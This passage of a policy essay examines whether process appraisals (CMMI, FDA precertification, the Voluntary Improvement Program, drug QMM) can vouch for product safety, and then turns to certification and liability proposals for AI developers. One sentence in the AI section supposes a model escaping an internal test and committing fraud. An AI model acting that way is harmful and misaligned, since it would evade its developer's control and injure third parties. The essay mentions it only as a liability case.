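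The formula also assumes that the next project is the same kind of task as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two projects are, such as software that lands an aircraft and software that controls it throughout the flight. They concluded that a developer's method supports "only modest claims" about its next product. Process evidence is thus limited by the same shortage of data as testing, though assessors may notice it less because they rarely write the calculation down. Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists more rigorous use of process evidence among the needs for future research.

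### The National Academies' objection

In *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007), a committee of the US National Academies examined how anyone could know that critical software was dependable. The committee accepted that better processes can lead to better software, but thought the link too weak to count as evidence about a particular system. It concluded that following a rigorous process is "not per se evidence of dependability".

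The committee's main reason was that software teams, unlike manufacturers, rarely make the same thing twice, so evidence about one system seldom applies to another. This difference also weakens the statistical theory behind levels 4 and 5. Even an organisation with the best possible process can produce seriously flawed software.

The committee especially criticized safety standards that prescribe more burdensome procedures for more dangerous software and imply that following the strictest ones produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. It said such claims had no scientific basis. The aviation standard DO-178, for example, requires a very laborious form of testing for the most critical software. One study found that this testing can miss a class of bugs that static analysis, which examines code automatically without running it, finds easily.

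Software can also do what its designers specified and still be dangerous. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and skidded on the wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. Reverse thrust became available only after nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment. An appraiser who checked whether the programmers had followed their process might well have found nothing wrong, because the software met its specification and the mistake was an assumption about how aircraft land.

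The committee wanted developers to bear the burden of proof for each system. It summed up its approach as explicit claims, evidence and expertise:

- Explicit claims say which properties users can rely on, how far and under what conditions. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but one that wrongly shows "go" only once in 100 million.
- Evidence connects the claim to the product. The maker of a radiotherapy machine might claim that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity, point to a mechanical interlock that limits it, and supply extensive tests of the interlock.
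- Expertise is necessary because the developer may choose its own methods, and must know when to depart from the usual ones.

A dependability case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that links them, and outsiders should be able to examine it. The case normally combines tests with analysis of the design and code, up to mathematical proof. The committee turned to analysis to address the limits of testing, since a proof can cover situations that no tester has tried. But analysis is expensive, and the committee expected that developers could afford compelling evidence only for small components. The National Research Council noted that formal methods, the most rigorous kind of analysis, had by then proved effective only for small and medium-sized critical systems. A developer therefore has to design the system so that a few small parts guarantee its most important properties.

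The committee still saw a role for process. A developer needs careful configuration management to show that the software in use is the version its engineers tested and analysed. The committee also wanted evaluators to consider the developer's staff, past record and methods, because they cannot easily judge whether test results are honest and complete without knowing who produced them. It suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the version of the aviation standard then in force, came from encouraging a culture of meticulous attention to safety. But whenever a developer changes the software, someone must re-examine the evidence, and the same would apply to a new version of an AI model.

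The committee complained of a pervasive lack of data on software failures and on whether particular development methods or certification schemes work. Its position therefore rests more on argument than on measurement. But the argument is strong, and the 49% average error in predicting defects among level 5 companies is what we would expect if it were right.

### The safety practices that CMMI left out

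Australia's Defence Materiel Organisation, which bought equipment for the armed forces, used CMMI appraisals to judge the risk of hiring a supplier. It noticed that the model's goals and practices did not mention safety, which came up only briefly in the explanatory notes. A supplier could therefore get a good rating and still be poor at safety work.

The Defence Materiel Organisation's *+SAFE, V1.2* (2007) added two process areas, safety management and safety engineering, to fill the gap. In the first, a company plans its safety work, monitors incidents and manages the suppliers of safety-related parts. In the second, it identifies hazards and possible accidents, assesses the risks, sets safety requirements, designs the product to meet them, and helps the customer decide whether to accept the product as safe.

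A company that makes pumps to deliver drugs into a patient's vein could reach level 3 under the general model by planning the project well, reviewing the code and testing the pump against its written requirements. Under +SAFE, it would also have to work out how the pump might hurt someone, for example if a nurse enters 50 instead of 5.0, and design the pump to guard against that.

ISO/IEC (2011) similarly called the ISO/IEC 15504 models an insufficient basis for assessing the development of complex safety-related systems, and added processes for safety management, safety engineering and safety qualification. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Safety* now offers safety practices as well. A general maturity level from before these additions provided very little information about safety, even if the appraisal was flawless.

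+SAFE improved the evidence about a developer's process, but the Defence Materiel Organisation stated that +SAFE was not for assessing a product. The organisation also intended ordinary CMMI appraisers to use it after a short training session, with little help from safety specialists. These appraisers can confirm that a company has analysed the hazards of its pump, but they are less likely than a specialist to notice a hazard the company has missed.

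### The FDA's plan to appraise the firm first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold, ran the most ambitious practical test of process evidence. From 2017 to 2022 it piloted software precertification, under which it would appraise a developer and then ask for less information about each of that developer's products. The pilot covered software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that diagnoses a disease, and was separate from the FDA's programme for manufacturing sites.

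Congress created the basic framework for regulating medical devices in 1976, with hardware in mind, but software companies expect to release improvements frequently. These companies also had to describe the same development process in every application. The FDA hoped to examine that process once and rely on the result for several products.

The FDA's precertification plan had four parts. In an excellence appraisal, FDA staff would judge whether a company had a sound culture of quality. They would then decide what kind of review a new product needed, based on its risk. A precertified company's product would go through a streamlined review, in which the appraisal replaced some of the usual software documents. Once the product was on sale, the company would monitor its performance and share the data.

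The appraisals covered five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. These principles were divided into twelve elements, many of them familiar from CMMI, including requirements management, configuration management, measurement, and verification and validation. According to a mid-year update from the FDA (2019), each appraisal took three or four days, at the company or at the agency's headquarters. The team included at least one expert each in software, clinical matters, premarket review, compliance and business operations.

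FDA staff did the appraisals, so the company did not choose and pay its appraisers as it would under CMMI. But the company and the FDA still agreed in advance on the boundaries of the organisation and on which products the team would examine. A company could have used those discussions to steer the appraisers towards its best work, as some had done with CMMI, though nobody reported this happening.

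The FDA enrolled only nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more respondents identical questions. In 2019 the FDA also invited other companies to volunteer products for testing.

### Old applications and new ones

The FDA first tested its plan on applications it had already reviewed. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on visits to the nine companies and public comments, then cut the applications down to the parts that streamlined review would keep. Experienced reviewers read the summary and the shortened applications and said whether they could reach a decision.

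In its 2019 update, the FDA reported that reviewers generally could, and that the test had met its objectives. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), was less encouraging. High-level appraisal summaries had raised more questions than they answered, especially among reviewers who had not seen the appraisals themselves. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further checks, or a detailed report to study alongside the application.

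The brief statement saves the most time but leaves the reviewer no way to catch an appraiser's mistake, while the detailed report restores much of the reading that the appraisal was supposed to remove. The test was also weak, because the staff had compiled the summary from several sources. It could show whether reviewers felt able to decide, but not whether appraising a particular company would have revealed a problem in that company's device.

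The second test used new applications. The FDA reviewed each product in the normal way, prepared a mock package for the same product under the new plan, and compared the two. It based its decisions only on the normal review, so no product reached patients because of an appraisal.

The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports interim results in which reviewers still needed documents showing that a product's clinical evidence and performance matched its intended use. The FDA had also withheld some of the usual software information from reviewers, and the amount they needed restored to reach a comparable outcome varied. Companies already collected plenty of data on usability and on how quickly they dealt with safety risks, but the FDA had trouble finding any measures of whether the products improved patients' health.

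### 250 indicators and no pass mark

During the appraisals, the FDA looked for ways to measure whether a company's process worked. It collected more than 250 indicators from the companies, public comments, and published research. Many overlapped because companies used different names and formulas for similar things. The FDA sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services, and security.

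The FDA found these figures more informative than written procedures alone, which agrees with the evidence from CMMI. Many of the figures, such as defects per thousand lines of code, are product evidence collected across a company, so in effect the FDA learned most about developers from how their earlier products had turned out.

Complaint rates can still be misleading. One common formula divides the complaints about a product in a given period by the units sold in that period. If an app with many existing users draws 100 complaints in a month when it sells 10,000 copies, its complaint rate is 1%. The next month sales double, but complaints rise only to 110 because most still come from earlier buyers. The rate falls to 0.55%, although the app is no better. A regulator that compared companies on this rate would favour those whose sales were growing fastest.

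The FDA never decided which indicators mattered or what counted as a good result. It had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and planned to choose criteria from what it learned. As a result, the findings were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The final report recommends defining the elements in advance, training dedicated appraisal teams and standardising their output. The SEI and its successors had spent three decades on those tasks for CMMI, and were still revising the sampling rules in 2018.

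### What an appraisal could not replace

The FDA's most important finding was that appraisals of a company could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This wording allows for exceptions, but the FDA named none. It considered device-specific reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. Even among low-risk devices, it could not yet identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

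A company that makes a watch app for detecting irregular heartbeats might do very well in its appraisal because its software has few defects, it tests every release automatically and it repairs faults within days. But if it tested the app mainly on people in their thirties, the app could miss many cases in people over 70, who are far more likely to have the condition. This could happen without any bug in the code. A reviewer would find the problem by comparing the people in the clinical study with the people who will use the app, and would have to repeat the comparison for the company's next product. The Warsaw accident had the same kind of cause, since the software did what its specification required in a situation the specification did not account for.

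Cybersecurity also depends on the device. Even if a company is generally careful, an attacker will look for a weakness in the particular product, such as in its wireless connection or third-party code.

The FDA gave no figures to support the finding, such as how often reviewers needed clinical information that an appraisal had not supplied. The finding seems more like the judgement of experienced reviewers than the result of an experiment. It is credible nonetheless, because the FDA had spent five years on the idea and still wanted a version of it. It also agrees with what the National Academies' committee had concluded 15 years earlier on quite different grounds.

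### Faults that a better pilot could fix

Many of the pilot's problems were unrelated to whether process evidence works. The FDA had no power to demand extra information, so it relied on what companies chose to provide and struggled to make their answers comparable. It had also limited formal use of the new approach to the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on sale, and few products qualified.

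Another drawback of the De Novo route was that special controls designed for an appraised company would also have applied to unappraised competitors. When the FDA accepts a device this way, the special controls it sets also cover later devices that are substantially equivalent. A new law could remove all of these obstacles, and the FDA said it would need one because the plan was not practical under its existing powers.

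The FDA could, however, have set the missing criteria without Congress. It could also have looked for a wider range of companies. Companies that volunteer for this kind of scrutiny are probably better run than most, and a test without badly run companies cannot show that an appraisal would detect one.

A larger and better designed pilot might have answered that question, but someone would still have had to check whether a given device works in patients and resists attack. The pilot was founded partly on the premise that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes results in safe and effective software. The National Academies' committee had rejected a very similar assumption, and the FDA did not set out to test the premise.

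### Critics and the case for shorter reviews

In a mailing-list post titled *The FAA [sic] Software Precertification Pilot Program*, the software researcher Jones (2022) complained that the final report contained no key findings and asked whether it was meant to be "wishy-washy". The criticism is fair about the lack of measurements, but it overlooks the admission about clinical and cybersecurity review, which would shape any later scheme.

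Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, warned the FDA early on that it lacked the legal authority for the plan. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), he said that the agency had wasted time and resources, blamed the industry for encouraging it, and feared that the FDA would now ask Congress for "unbridled power". That fear was reasonable, because an agency that judges a company's culture without published criteria has a great deal of discretion, and a company that fails has little basis for an appeal.

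Thompson preferred a method from the FDA's 2019 paper on medical software that uses machine learning. A company describes in advance how its algorithm may change and how it will test each change, and the FDA approves that plan along with the product. The company can then release updates within the plan. The method handles frequent updates by requiring more evidence about the product. Thompson said that the FDA had already approved several products this way under existing law.

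The FDA still believed that appraisals could shorten individual reviews. Its revised idea was to appraise companies for devices at every level of risk and use the results to do fewer individual reviews. The remaining reviews would concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal cannot reveal. This has some precedent in US law, which already allows certain devices of low to moderate risk onto the market based on the maker's quality system and other general controls.

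This more modest proposal is sensible, because a company may well control versions or handle complaints the same way for all its products. How much time the FDA saves depends on how many products the company has. Five appraisers working four eight-hour days take 160 hours. If an appraisal spares reviewers 30 hours per product, a figure invented for illustration, the FDA saves time only when a company submits at least six products before its next appraisal is due. For a company with one product, the appraisal takes the agency 130 hours more than it saves.

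Start-ups would therefore be expensive to appraise, and they would have little past data to show. Thompson raised the data problem himself, although his clients are mostly established companies that would gain from it. The FDA could charge start-ups nothing extra and accept the loss, or leave them in the ordinary review, where they would wait longer than their larger competitors even if their products were better.

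## Lighter inspection for appraised medical device makers

The FDA gave up on software precertification but kept a separate programme for manufacturing sites, now called the Voluntary Improvement Program. Since 2018 the agency has offered medical device makers fewer routine inspections and quicker decisions on manufacturing changes if they undergo a yearly appraisal based on CMMI. The programme began as a pilot and became permanent in 2021, according to ISACA, which owns CMMI. About 120 sites had joined by 2024.

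The FDA had concluded that device makers focused on complying with its rules and paid too little attention to quality beyond them. It looked for a remedy through the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership that includes regulators, manufacturers and patient groups. In 2015 Deloitte & Touche and the consortium compared maturity models from several industries and chose CMMI.

### Three warnings from earlier users

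The choice brought immediate complaints from people who had had bad experiences with CMMI. The FDA therefore consulted companies that used the model, in fields from software to oceanographic products, and the Defense Department, whose contractors often worked below their rated levels. The CMMI Institute's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* lists three things that had gone wrong:

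- When a company needed a certain level to get a benefit, the level became a new compliance exercise, and the company adopted practices it could not sustain.
- When managers imposed the model from above as a checklist, it added work and people's behaviour no longer reflected how they really did the job.
- When appraisers used the rigorous method that an official rating requires, the company stopped improving and started producing documents for the appraisal.

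The warning about required levels matters most, because a regulator that wants to reward good companies will naturally set a pass mark. The pilot report gives no cases or numbers to support any of its three warnings, but they match what the Defense Department had found by 2007.

### A design with no pass mark

The FDA set no minimum level. A site could score badly and keep its benefits if it was open about its weaknesses and worked on them. However, the FDA admitted only sites whose inspection or audit in the previous five years had ended in "no action indicated" or "voluntary action indicated". The second result means that inspectors found problems but the agency saw no need to act on them.

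The appraisers used CMMI's less formal evaluation method, which gives no official rating. A team of at least two spent about five days on site, mostly interviewing staff and watching them work. They read few documents because FDA inspectors had already reviewed the site's procedures several times. Because this method produces weaker evidence than a full appraisal, the FDA required sites to repeat it every year. It also kept the right to inspect "for cause", meaning in response to signs of a safety problem.

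At first the FDA kept the details of the model and the questions secret so that sites could not build new procedures around them. The Software Engineering Institute, by contrast, had published its questionnaire in 1987. The secrecy made sites nervous, so they prepared as they would for an inspection, and appraisers spent the first day winning their trust. The CMMI Institute responded by pairing newcomers with experienced participants and opening a training course to the companies' staff.

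By June 2019, 37 industry employees had trained as appraisal team members. Some helped appraise their own site, which lowered the cost of the appraisal, but they could not answer questions for their colleagues or guide them. This arrangement does little harm while sites have no required level to reach. If the FDA introduced a pass mark, those employees would know how to coach their colleagues to meet it.

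### What a site gives and what it gets

The FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) sets out the current terms. After a site applies, the FDA aims to check its compliance record within five days. The site then signs a contract with ISACA for an appraisal, with a target of 90 days from enrolment. During the pilot this took 116 days on average, largely because of contract negotiations.

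Within 30 days of the appraisal, the FDA receives the site's score in each practice area, but not the detailed findings or the site's improvement plan. The site decides which weaknesses to work on, meets its lead appraiser every quarter, and chooses which performance measures to submit. The FDA can see those measures. Staff can speak more frankly when the regulator won't read what they said, but the FDA cannot tell whether a site is working on its most dangerous weakness or the one easiest to fix.

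In return, a new participant gets two years without a routine surveillance inspection, according to the FDA's webinar *The Voluntary Improvement Program* (2024). Unlike precertification, this needed no new law, because Congress has since 2017 required the FDA to schedule device inspections by risk and allowed it to add its own criteria.

The other benefits apply mainly to the highest-risk devices, which need full premarket approval. Suppose a pacemaker factory wants a robot to apply an adhesive that workers now apply by hand. The factory must normally notify the FDA 30 days before the change. A participating factory can send a shorter notice that leaves out how it will monitor the new step and why it chose its sampling method, because the appraisal is supposed to have covered how it handles both. It must still summarise its tests of the new joint. The FDA aims to answer within 10 days if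 the change improves quality, and within 25 days if the company wants to move production to another participating site.

The FDA may suspend a site's benefits, and eventually remove the site, if it does any of the following:

- misses a quarterly meeting or withholds its measures for more than 60 days without telling the appraiser
- delays its next appraisal by more than 90 days without the FDA's agreement
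- gives false or misleading information
- pays the appraiser more than 30 days late

The FDA can also remove a site for failing to resolve a safety problem or for any other reason that serves public health. The listed grounds for removal include late payment but not a low score, although the guidance says that benefits are for sites with "sustained or improved capabilities and performance". In practice, relief depends on a clean record at entry and continued participation. That record can be old, and if the pilot's five-year limit still applies, a two-year reprieve could leave seven years between routine inspections.

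### Risk management and suppliers

The pilot used only 11 of the 25 practice areas in CMMI 2.0 because it was limited to manufacturing and its designers wanted to finish each appraisal in five working days. The 11 included planning, configuration management, governance, measurement and requirements. Risk management was not among them, which is surprising for factories that make heart valves and infusion pumps.

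The CMMI Institute gives three reasons. Participants had already satisfied inspectors that they managed risk as the regulations require. The FDA had reviewed the risk assessments for their existing products and would review those for new products. Since the pilot was about manufacturing, the requirements practice area was a better place to check whether a factory had turned the results of its risk analysis into specifications.

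The point about specifications is reasonable. If a company's analysis shows that a seal must withstand a certain pressure, appraisers can check that the factory's instructions include that requirement. The argument from past compliance is weaker. Risk management is still the top reason inspectors cite device makers for breaking quality rules, according to *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*, a June 2026 report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A site can receive such a citation, be classified as "voluntary action indicated" and still qualify.

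Supplier management was also outside the pilot's scope. Yet the 2023 guidance lets participants omit from a change notice how they evaluated a new supplier, on the grounds that the appraisal has examined their ability to control their processes. The guidance still describes a first appraisal of 11 practice areas. Unless supplier management is now one of them, the FDA has stopped asking for information that the appraisal does not provide.

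### What the pilot found

By June 2019, 51 sites had enrolled and 46 were still active, 16 of them outside the United States. They belonged to 23 companies, and only six were small manufacturers. Appraisers had carried out 40 first appraisals and 11 repeat appraisals a year after the first. Five sites had left, one of them because the relief was of little value to it.

The quicker reviews worked fairly well:

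| Request | Ordinary period | Pilot's goal | Pilot's result | Goal since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing change notice | 30 days | 5 business days | Average of 7 business days for 98 notices | 10 days |
| Move to another site | 180 days | 10 business days | 13, 23 and 95 days | 25 days |

Reviewers finished 66% of the notices within the five-day goal, averaging 3.1 business days on those. The remaining third must therefore have averaged about 15 business days. Of the changes, 55% were meant to improve quality directly or indirectly, and the rest were about evenly split between cutting costs and securing supplies.

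The FDA also waived four product pre-approval inspections. It made three for-cause inspections and found that the companies had responded properly. Inspectors made routine inspections of two more sites by mistake, because they did not know the sites were participating, and found nothing wrong.

Those five inspections were the main outside check on the participants, and five is too few to show much. Even if 45% of participating sites had faults that an inspector would report, all five inspections would still be clean about one time in 20. The two accidental inspections are more useful than the other three, since nobody chose those sites because of a suspected problem. The FDA could have learned much more by inspecting 20 participants at random.

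The appraisals found that, across the sites, the formal system for correcting and preventing faults was used more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. Inspections had missed this, and the consortium set up a project to fix it. The finding is a good argument for interviewing staff, who are more likely than a procedure manual to reveal that a procedure doesn't work.

The claims about patients are harder to assess. The CMMI Institute says that 882 high-risk patients received treatment because of faster reviews, and that sites improved their quality performance by 11% to 46%, but it does not explain how either figure was calculated.

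### More participants and slower reviews

By October 2024 participants were submitting about 38% of all 30-day notices, up from less than 1% at the start. The fast queue became less of an advantage as more notices entered it. The average review time rose with the volume, and FDA staff admitted in the webinar that they were missing their target more often than they would like.

Some of the delay came from the shorter form. Companies complained that reviewers kept asking for test reports and sample sizes, and wondered why the appraisal had not settled these questions. Sara Royce, who leads a team that reviews implanted heart devices, replied that reviewers still had to understand the change and how the tests showed the device remained safe. Reviewers in the precertification pilot had also asked for product information that an appraisal was supposed to replace.

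### Did recalls fall?

The FDA's most important claim is that the programme makes devices safer. In the webinar slides, *The Voluntary Improvement Program*, Keith (2024) counted recalls at participating sites back to 2013, five years before the pilot began. For 2018 onwards, she also compared Class I recalls, which involve a reasonable chance of serious injury or death.

| Year | All recalls, participating sites | Class I, participating sites | Class I, other sites |
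|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60 | – | – |
| 2014 | 73 | – | – |
| 2015 | 58 | – | – |
| 2016 | 49 | – | – |
| 2017 | 59 | – | – |
| 2018 | 80 | 8 | 43 |
| 2019 | 41 | 12 | 67 |
| 2020 | 50 | 7 | 38 |
| 2021 | 50 | 8 | 64 |
| 2022 | 46 | 6 | 59 |
| 2023 | 29 | 2 | 100 |

Keith put the recent trend at 10 fewer recalls a year for participants and 5 fewer for everyone else. The contrast is greater in proportion, because the other sites had roughly 840 recalls a year between them. But the figure of 10 seems to come from just three years, 2021 to 2023, and starting in 2020 would reduce it to 6.7. Recalls at the participants' sites fell faster between 2014 and 2016, by 12 a year, when there was no programme.

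The entry rules alone could also produce a fall in recalls. Imagine 100 identical factories, each with a 25% chance of a recall in any year. Half of those with a recall last year then fail an inspection and cannot join. That leaves 87.5 eligible factories on average, of which 12.5 had a recall, or 14%. If all of them enrol, a chart of their past recalls will show a drop from 25% to 14% in the year before enrolment, although no factory has improved. The actual fall, from 46 recalls in 2022 to 29 in 2023, is proportionally slightly smaller. Nobody knows how strong this effect was in the real programme, and the FDA did not adjust for it.

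Fewer inspections may also mean fewer recalls, because inspectors sometimes find the fault that leads to one. The two groups are also very different. Participants had about 0.4 recalls per site in 2022, compared with about 0.04 per firm for other manufacturers, if the count of nearly 22,000 manufacturers in the FDA's *2024 CDRH Safety Report* (2024) is a fair guide. Participating sites are probably larger and make riskier products, so comparing them with other sites is a poor way to estimate how they would have done without the programme.

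The Class I figures are the best evidence in the FDA's favour. Participants averaged 8.2 such recalls a year from 2018 to 2022, so a year with two or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if recalls were independent. Meanwhile, the number at other sites rose to 100. The difference is striking, but it rests on one year, and the entry rules could also have affected it.

In the webinar, Keith called the comparison preliminary. The FDA's safety report went further and claimed a "year-over-year downward trend in recalls", although participants' recalls rose in 2020 and stayed level in 2021. A fairer test would count each site's recalls before and after the date it joined, and compare them with recalls at eligible sites that joined later. The FDA should already have most of the data for this.

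### Who pays and who reports the results

Each site pays for its own appraisal. During the pilot, an appraisal cost under $80,000, and less for small companies, while an inspection or regulatory audit cost a site an estimated $140,000 to $350,000. ISACA owns the model, certifies the appraisers, runs the appraisals and keeps the detailed results. The FDA has a seat on the programme's governing committee, regards ISACA as independent, and says it has procedures to prevent conflicts of interest among appraisers.

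Those procedures don't remove ISACA's interest in the programme's success. In the pilot, its subsidiary the CMMI Institute acted as the "neutral" project manager and surveyed the participants. The resulting report, which the FDA attributes to the consortium, recommended making the programme permanent. Of 236 people surveyed, 91.5% described their experience as positive and none as negative. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports similar results from a 2024 survey, which an ISACA manager presented. These surveys show that companies like the appraisals, which matters for a voluntary scheme, but they are little evidence of whether devices became safer.

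Craven also quotes a manager at Fisher & Paykel Healthcare who was pleased to have had the same lead appraiser for six years. An appraiser who knows a factory that well can probably give better advice, but may find it harder to give a low score. That matters because the FDA may use the scores when it plans inspections.

By October 2024, no issue raised during an appraisal had put a site's participation at risk. The FDA presented this as good news, and it may be, but appraisers do not check compliance with the regulations, so they could easily miss a fault that would get a site removed.

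### The programme in 2026

The FDA said in April 2025 that it was "very committed" to the programme. Its web page on the programme, *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023), was still online in 2026, but part of it describes the 2023 policy as a draft. The latest figures on enrolment and recalls appear to be from October 2024.

The FDA's *QMSR* states that on 2 February 2026 the agency replaced its quality rules for device makers and the way it inspects them. A site that qualified on an older inspection has therefore shown that it met the previous rules. RAPS's *Tarver* reports that the agency also cut staff in 2025 and that device officials were still rebuilding their teams in October 2026. Since the 10-day and 25-day goals apply only when resources permit, companies may find that an appraisal saves them less time than they expected.

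### Drug makers get a score but no relief

The FDA's drug centre has a similar programme called Quality Management Maturity, which began as a response to drug shortages. In 2019 a government task force recommended a system for rating drug factories so that buyers could reward reliable ones (Eglovitch 2026, *QMM*). A separate FDA plan to collect quality data from manufacturers met strong opposition and became voluntary. That plan eventually evolved into the present programme, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Prototype Assessment*.

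Three assessors visit a factory for up to five days and score its answers on a five-level scale. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) gives the scale for a question about how risk affects decisions. At level 1 the factory ignores risk, and at level 2 it considers risk inconsistently. At level 3 it considers risk systematically in commercial manufacturing, and at level 4 it does so at every stage of a product's life. At level 5 it has optimised the whole approach.

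Nine sites took part in 2024. Their average scores across the five practice areas ranged from 2.4 to 4.6, a wide spread for volunteers. Employee engagement had the highest average, at 4.1. Quality risk management, a topic within those areas, averaged 3.3, and seven of the nine sites scored 3.3 or less. The sample is tiny and the sites are drug factories, but the scores are a further reason to doubt that device makers with acceptable inspection records can skip an appraisal of risk management.

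Twum also reports that some of the scales were too complicated and that assessors scored them inconsistently. The FDA has since simplified the scales but has not said how often assessors disagreed, so the gap between a score of 3.6 and one of 3.8 may not reflect a real difference.

The FDA planned to accept up to nine more sites with acceptable inspection records for the third group, in 2026. Its own drug-centre staff assess the sites, and nobody from the office that enforces manufacturing rules takes part. Each site receives its scores, a list of strengths and possible improvements, and two follow-up meetings.

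The FDA once discussed giving mature drug makers more freedom to change their manufacturing. ICH Q12, an international guideline, sets a precedent by making easier manufacturing changes depend on an effective quality system. The 2026 notice offers neither this freedom nor fewer inspections. Drug makers therefore have little reason to game their scores, but also little reason to volunteer. The programme's only reward so far is advice, although Twum still names incentives for manufacturers as the lasting solution to shortages.

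## What proposals for AI developers offer and what they ask in return

The FDA's programme for device makers offers fewer inspections and quicker decisions, but an injured patient can still sue the manufacturer. Several recent proposals for AI developers would go further and block some lawsuits. Others would let compliance with one set of rules count as compliance with another, or speed up government review. In return, a developer would have to obtain a certificate, publish documents or sign a commitment.

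None of these proposals grades developers on a maturity scale like CMMI's. By December 2026, California had passed a verification scheme after dropping the scheme's liability shield, and Texas had enacted a narrow defence. Broader shields had made little progress.

### Ball's plan for licensed certifiers

The most detailed plan comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to write safety and security standards and certify developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part. If someone misused a certified developer's model, the victims could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence.

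Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Under current law, the hospital might argue that the developer was negligent because its safeguards were weak. Under Ball's plan, the certificate would defeat that claim unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certificate would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escapes from an internal test. It also would not affect claims under statutes such as consumer protection law.

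The private body would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw its protection from those that didn't comply. Ball wanted these bodies to judge the whole company, including its internal processes and all its models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. At that rate, a company would release about 50 updates between audits. Certifiers could also write tests for individual models, but for most updates the certificate would depend on evidence about the company's processes.

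Ball expected several certifiers to compete and saw a risk that developers would choose the most lenient. If the commission found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer with that certifier would lose protection. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers. CMMI has no comparable penalty for a lax appraiser's other clients. However, the commission might hesitate to strip protection from several large companies because of one company's misconduct, and Ball called the measure a blunt instrument. He left open whether people injured while a certificate was valid could sue after a revocation.

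The market would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, estimated that there were roughly five frontier labs. If three certifiers shared five clients, the average certifier would lose 60% of its business when one client left. Practitioners complained about "easy" CMMI appraisers even though those appraisers have thousands of organisations to serve. Ball suggested limits on hiring from the industry and on staff's financial interests, but these would not make a certifier less dependent on its clients.

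Ball argued against lawsuits by comparing AI to railways, electricity and telephones, because he thought it would become just as basic to the economy. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the phone company. Negligence also depends on whether a developer could have foreseen the harm, and he argued that almost any use of general intelligence is foreseeable. He added that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

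The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a phone company does not write the fraudster's script and has little way of telling a fraudulent call from an honest one. An AI developer can make its model harder to trick into giving dangerous help and can monitor for illicit requests, and Ball lists both among the safeguards developers should adopt. He is more persuasive about uncertainty, since without some other standard, judges and juries with no special expertise would decide what counts as reasonable care, one unusual case at a time.

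Ball was willing to accept weaker protection from liability for certified developers. In one version, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could overcome the presumption with evidence. In another, full protection would apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began as a similar trade. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. In its 2025 form, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each designation would have lasted three years. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the developer's reward as civil immunity for harm caused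 by a certified system. The law firm Pillsbury called it an affirmative defence, which a developer would have to raise and prove in court.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 in April 2025, but it stalled later that year. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom planned to try again in 2026, in California and other states, with a different kind of legal protection. The January 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards. A later version, described in the California Assembly's bill analysis *SB 813*, would also have required the commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

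In June, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan agreed to make SB 813 work with her bill, AB 1405, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These organisations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Their audits can cover a developer's controls and processes as well as the systems themselves. The law sets no expiry date for an audit, and it contains no commission, pair of standards or shield.

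Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If a developer does and someone later sues it over a harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit could therefore help the developer show that it took care, but a critical one would presumably help the person suing, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to commission one. Verifiers may accept payment from the companies they examine if it is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result, but a dissatisfied company can still hire a different verifier next time.

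Fathom got the verification system it sought but not the incentive meant to bring developers into it. It still supported the outcome, and when Newsom released a roadmap in November for carrying out the state's new AI laws, Fathom (2026) announced that the roadmap reflected its recommendations.

### Shields in return for documents

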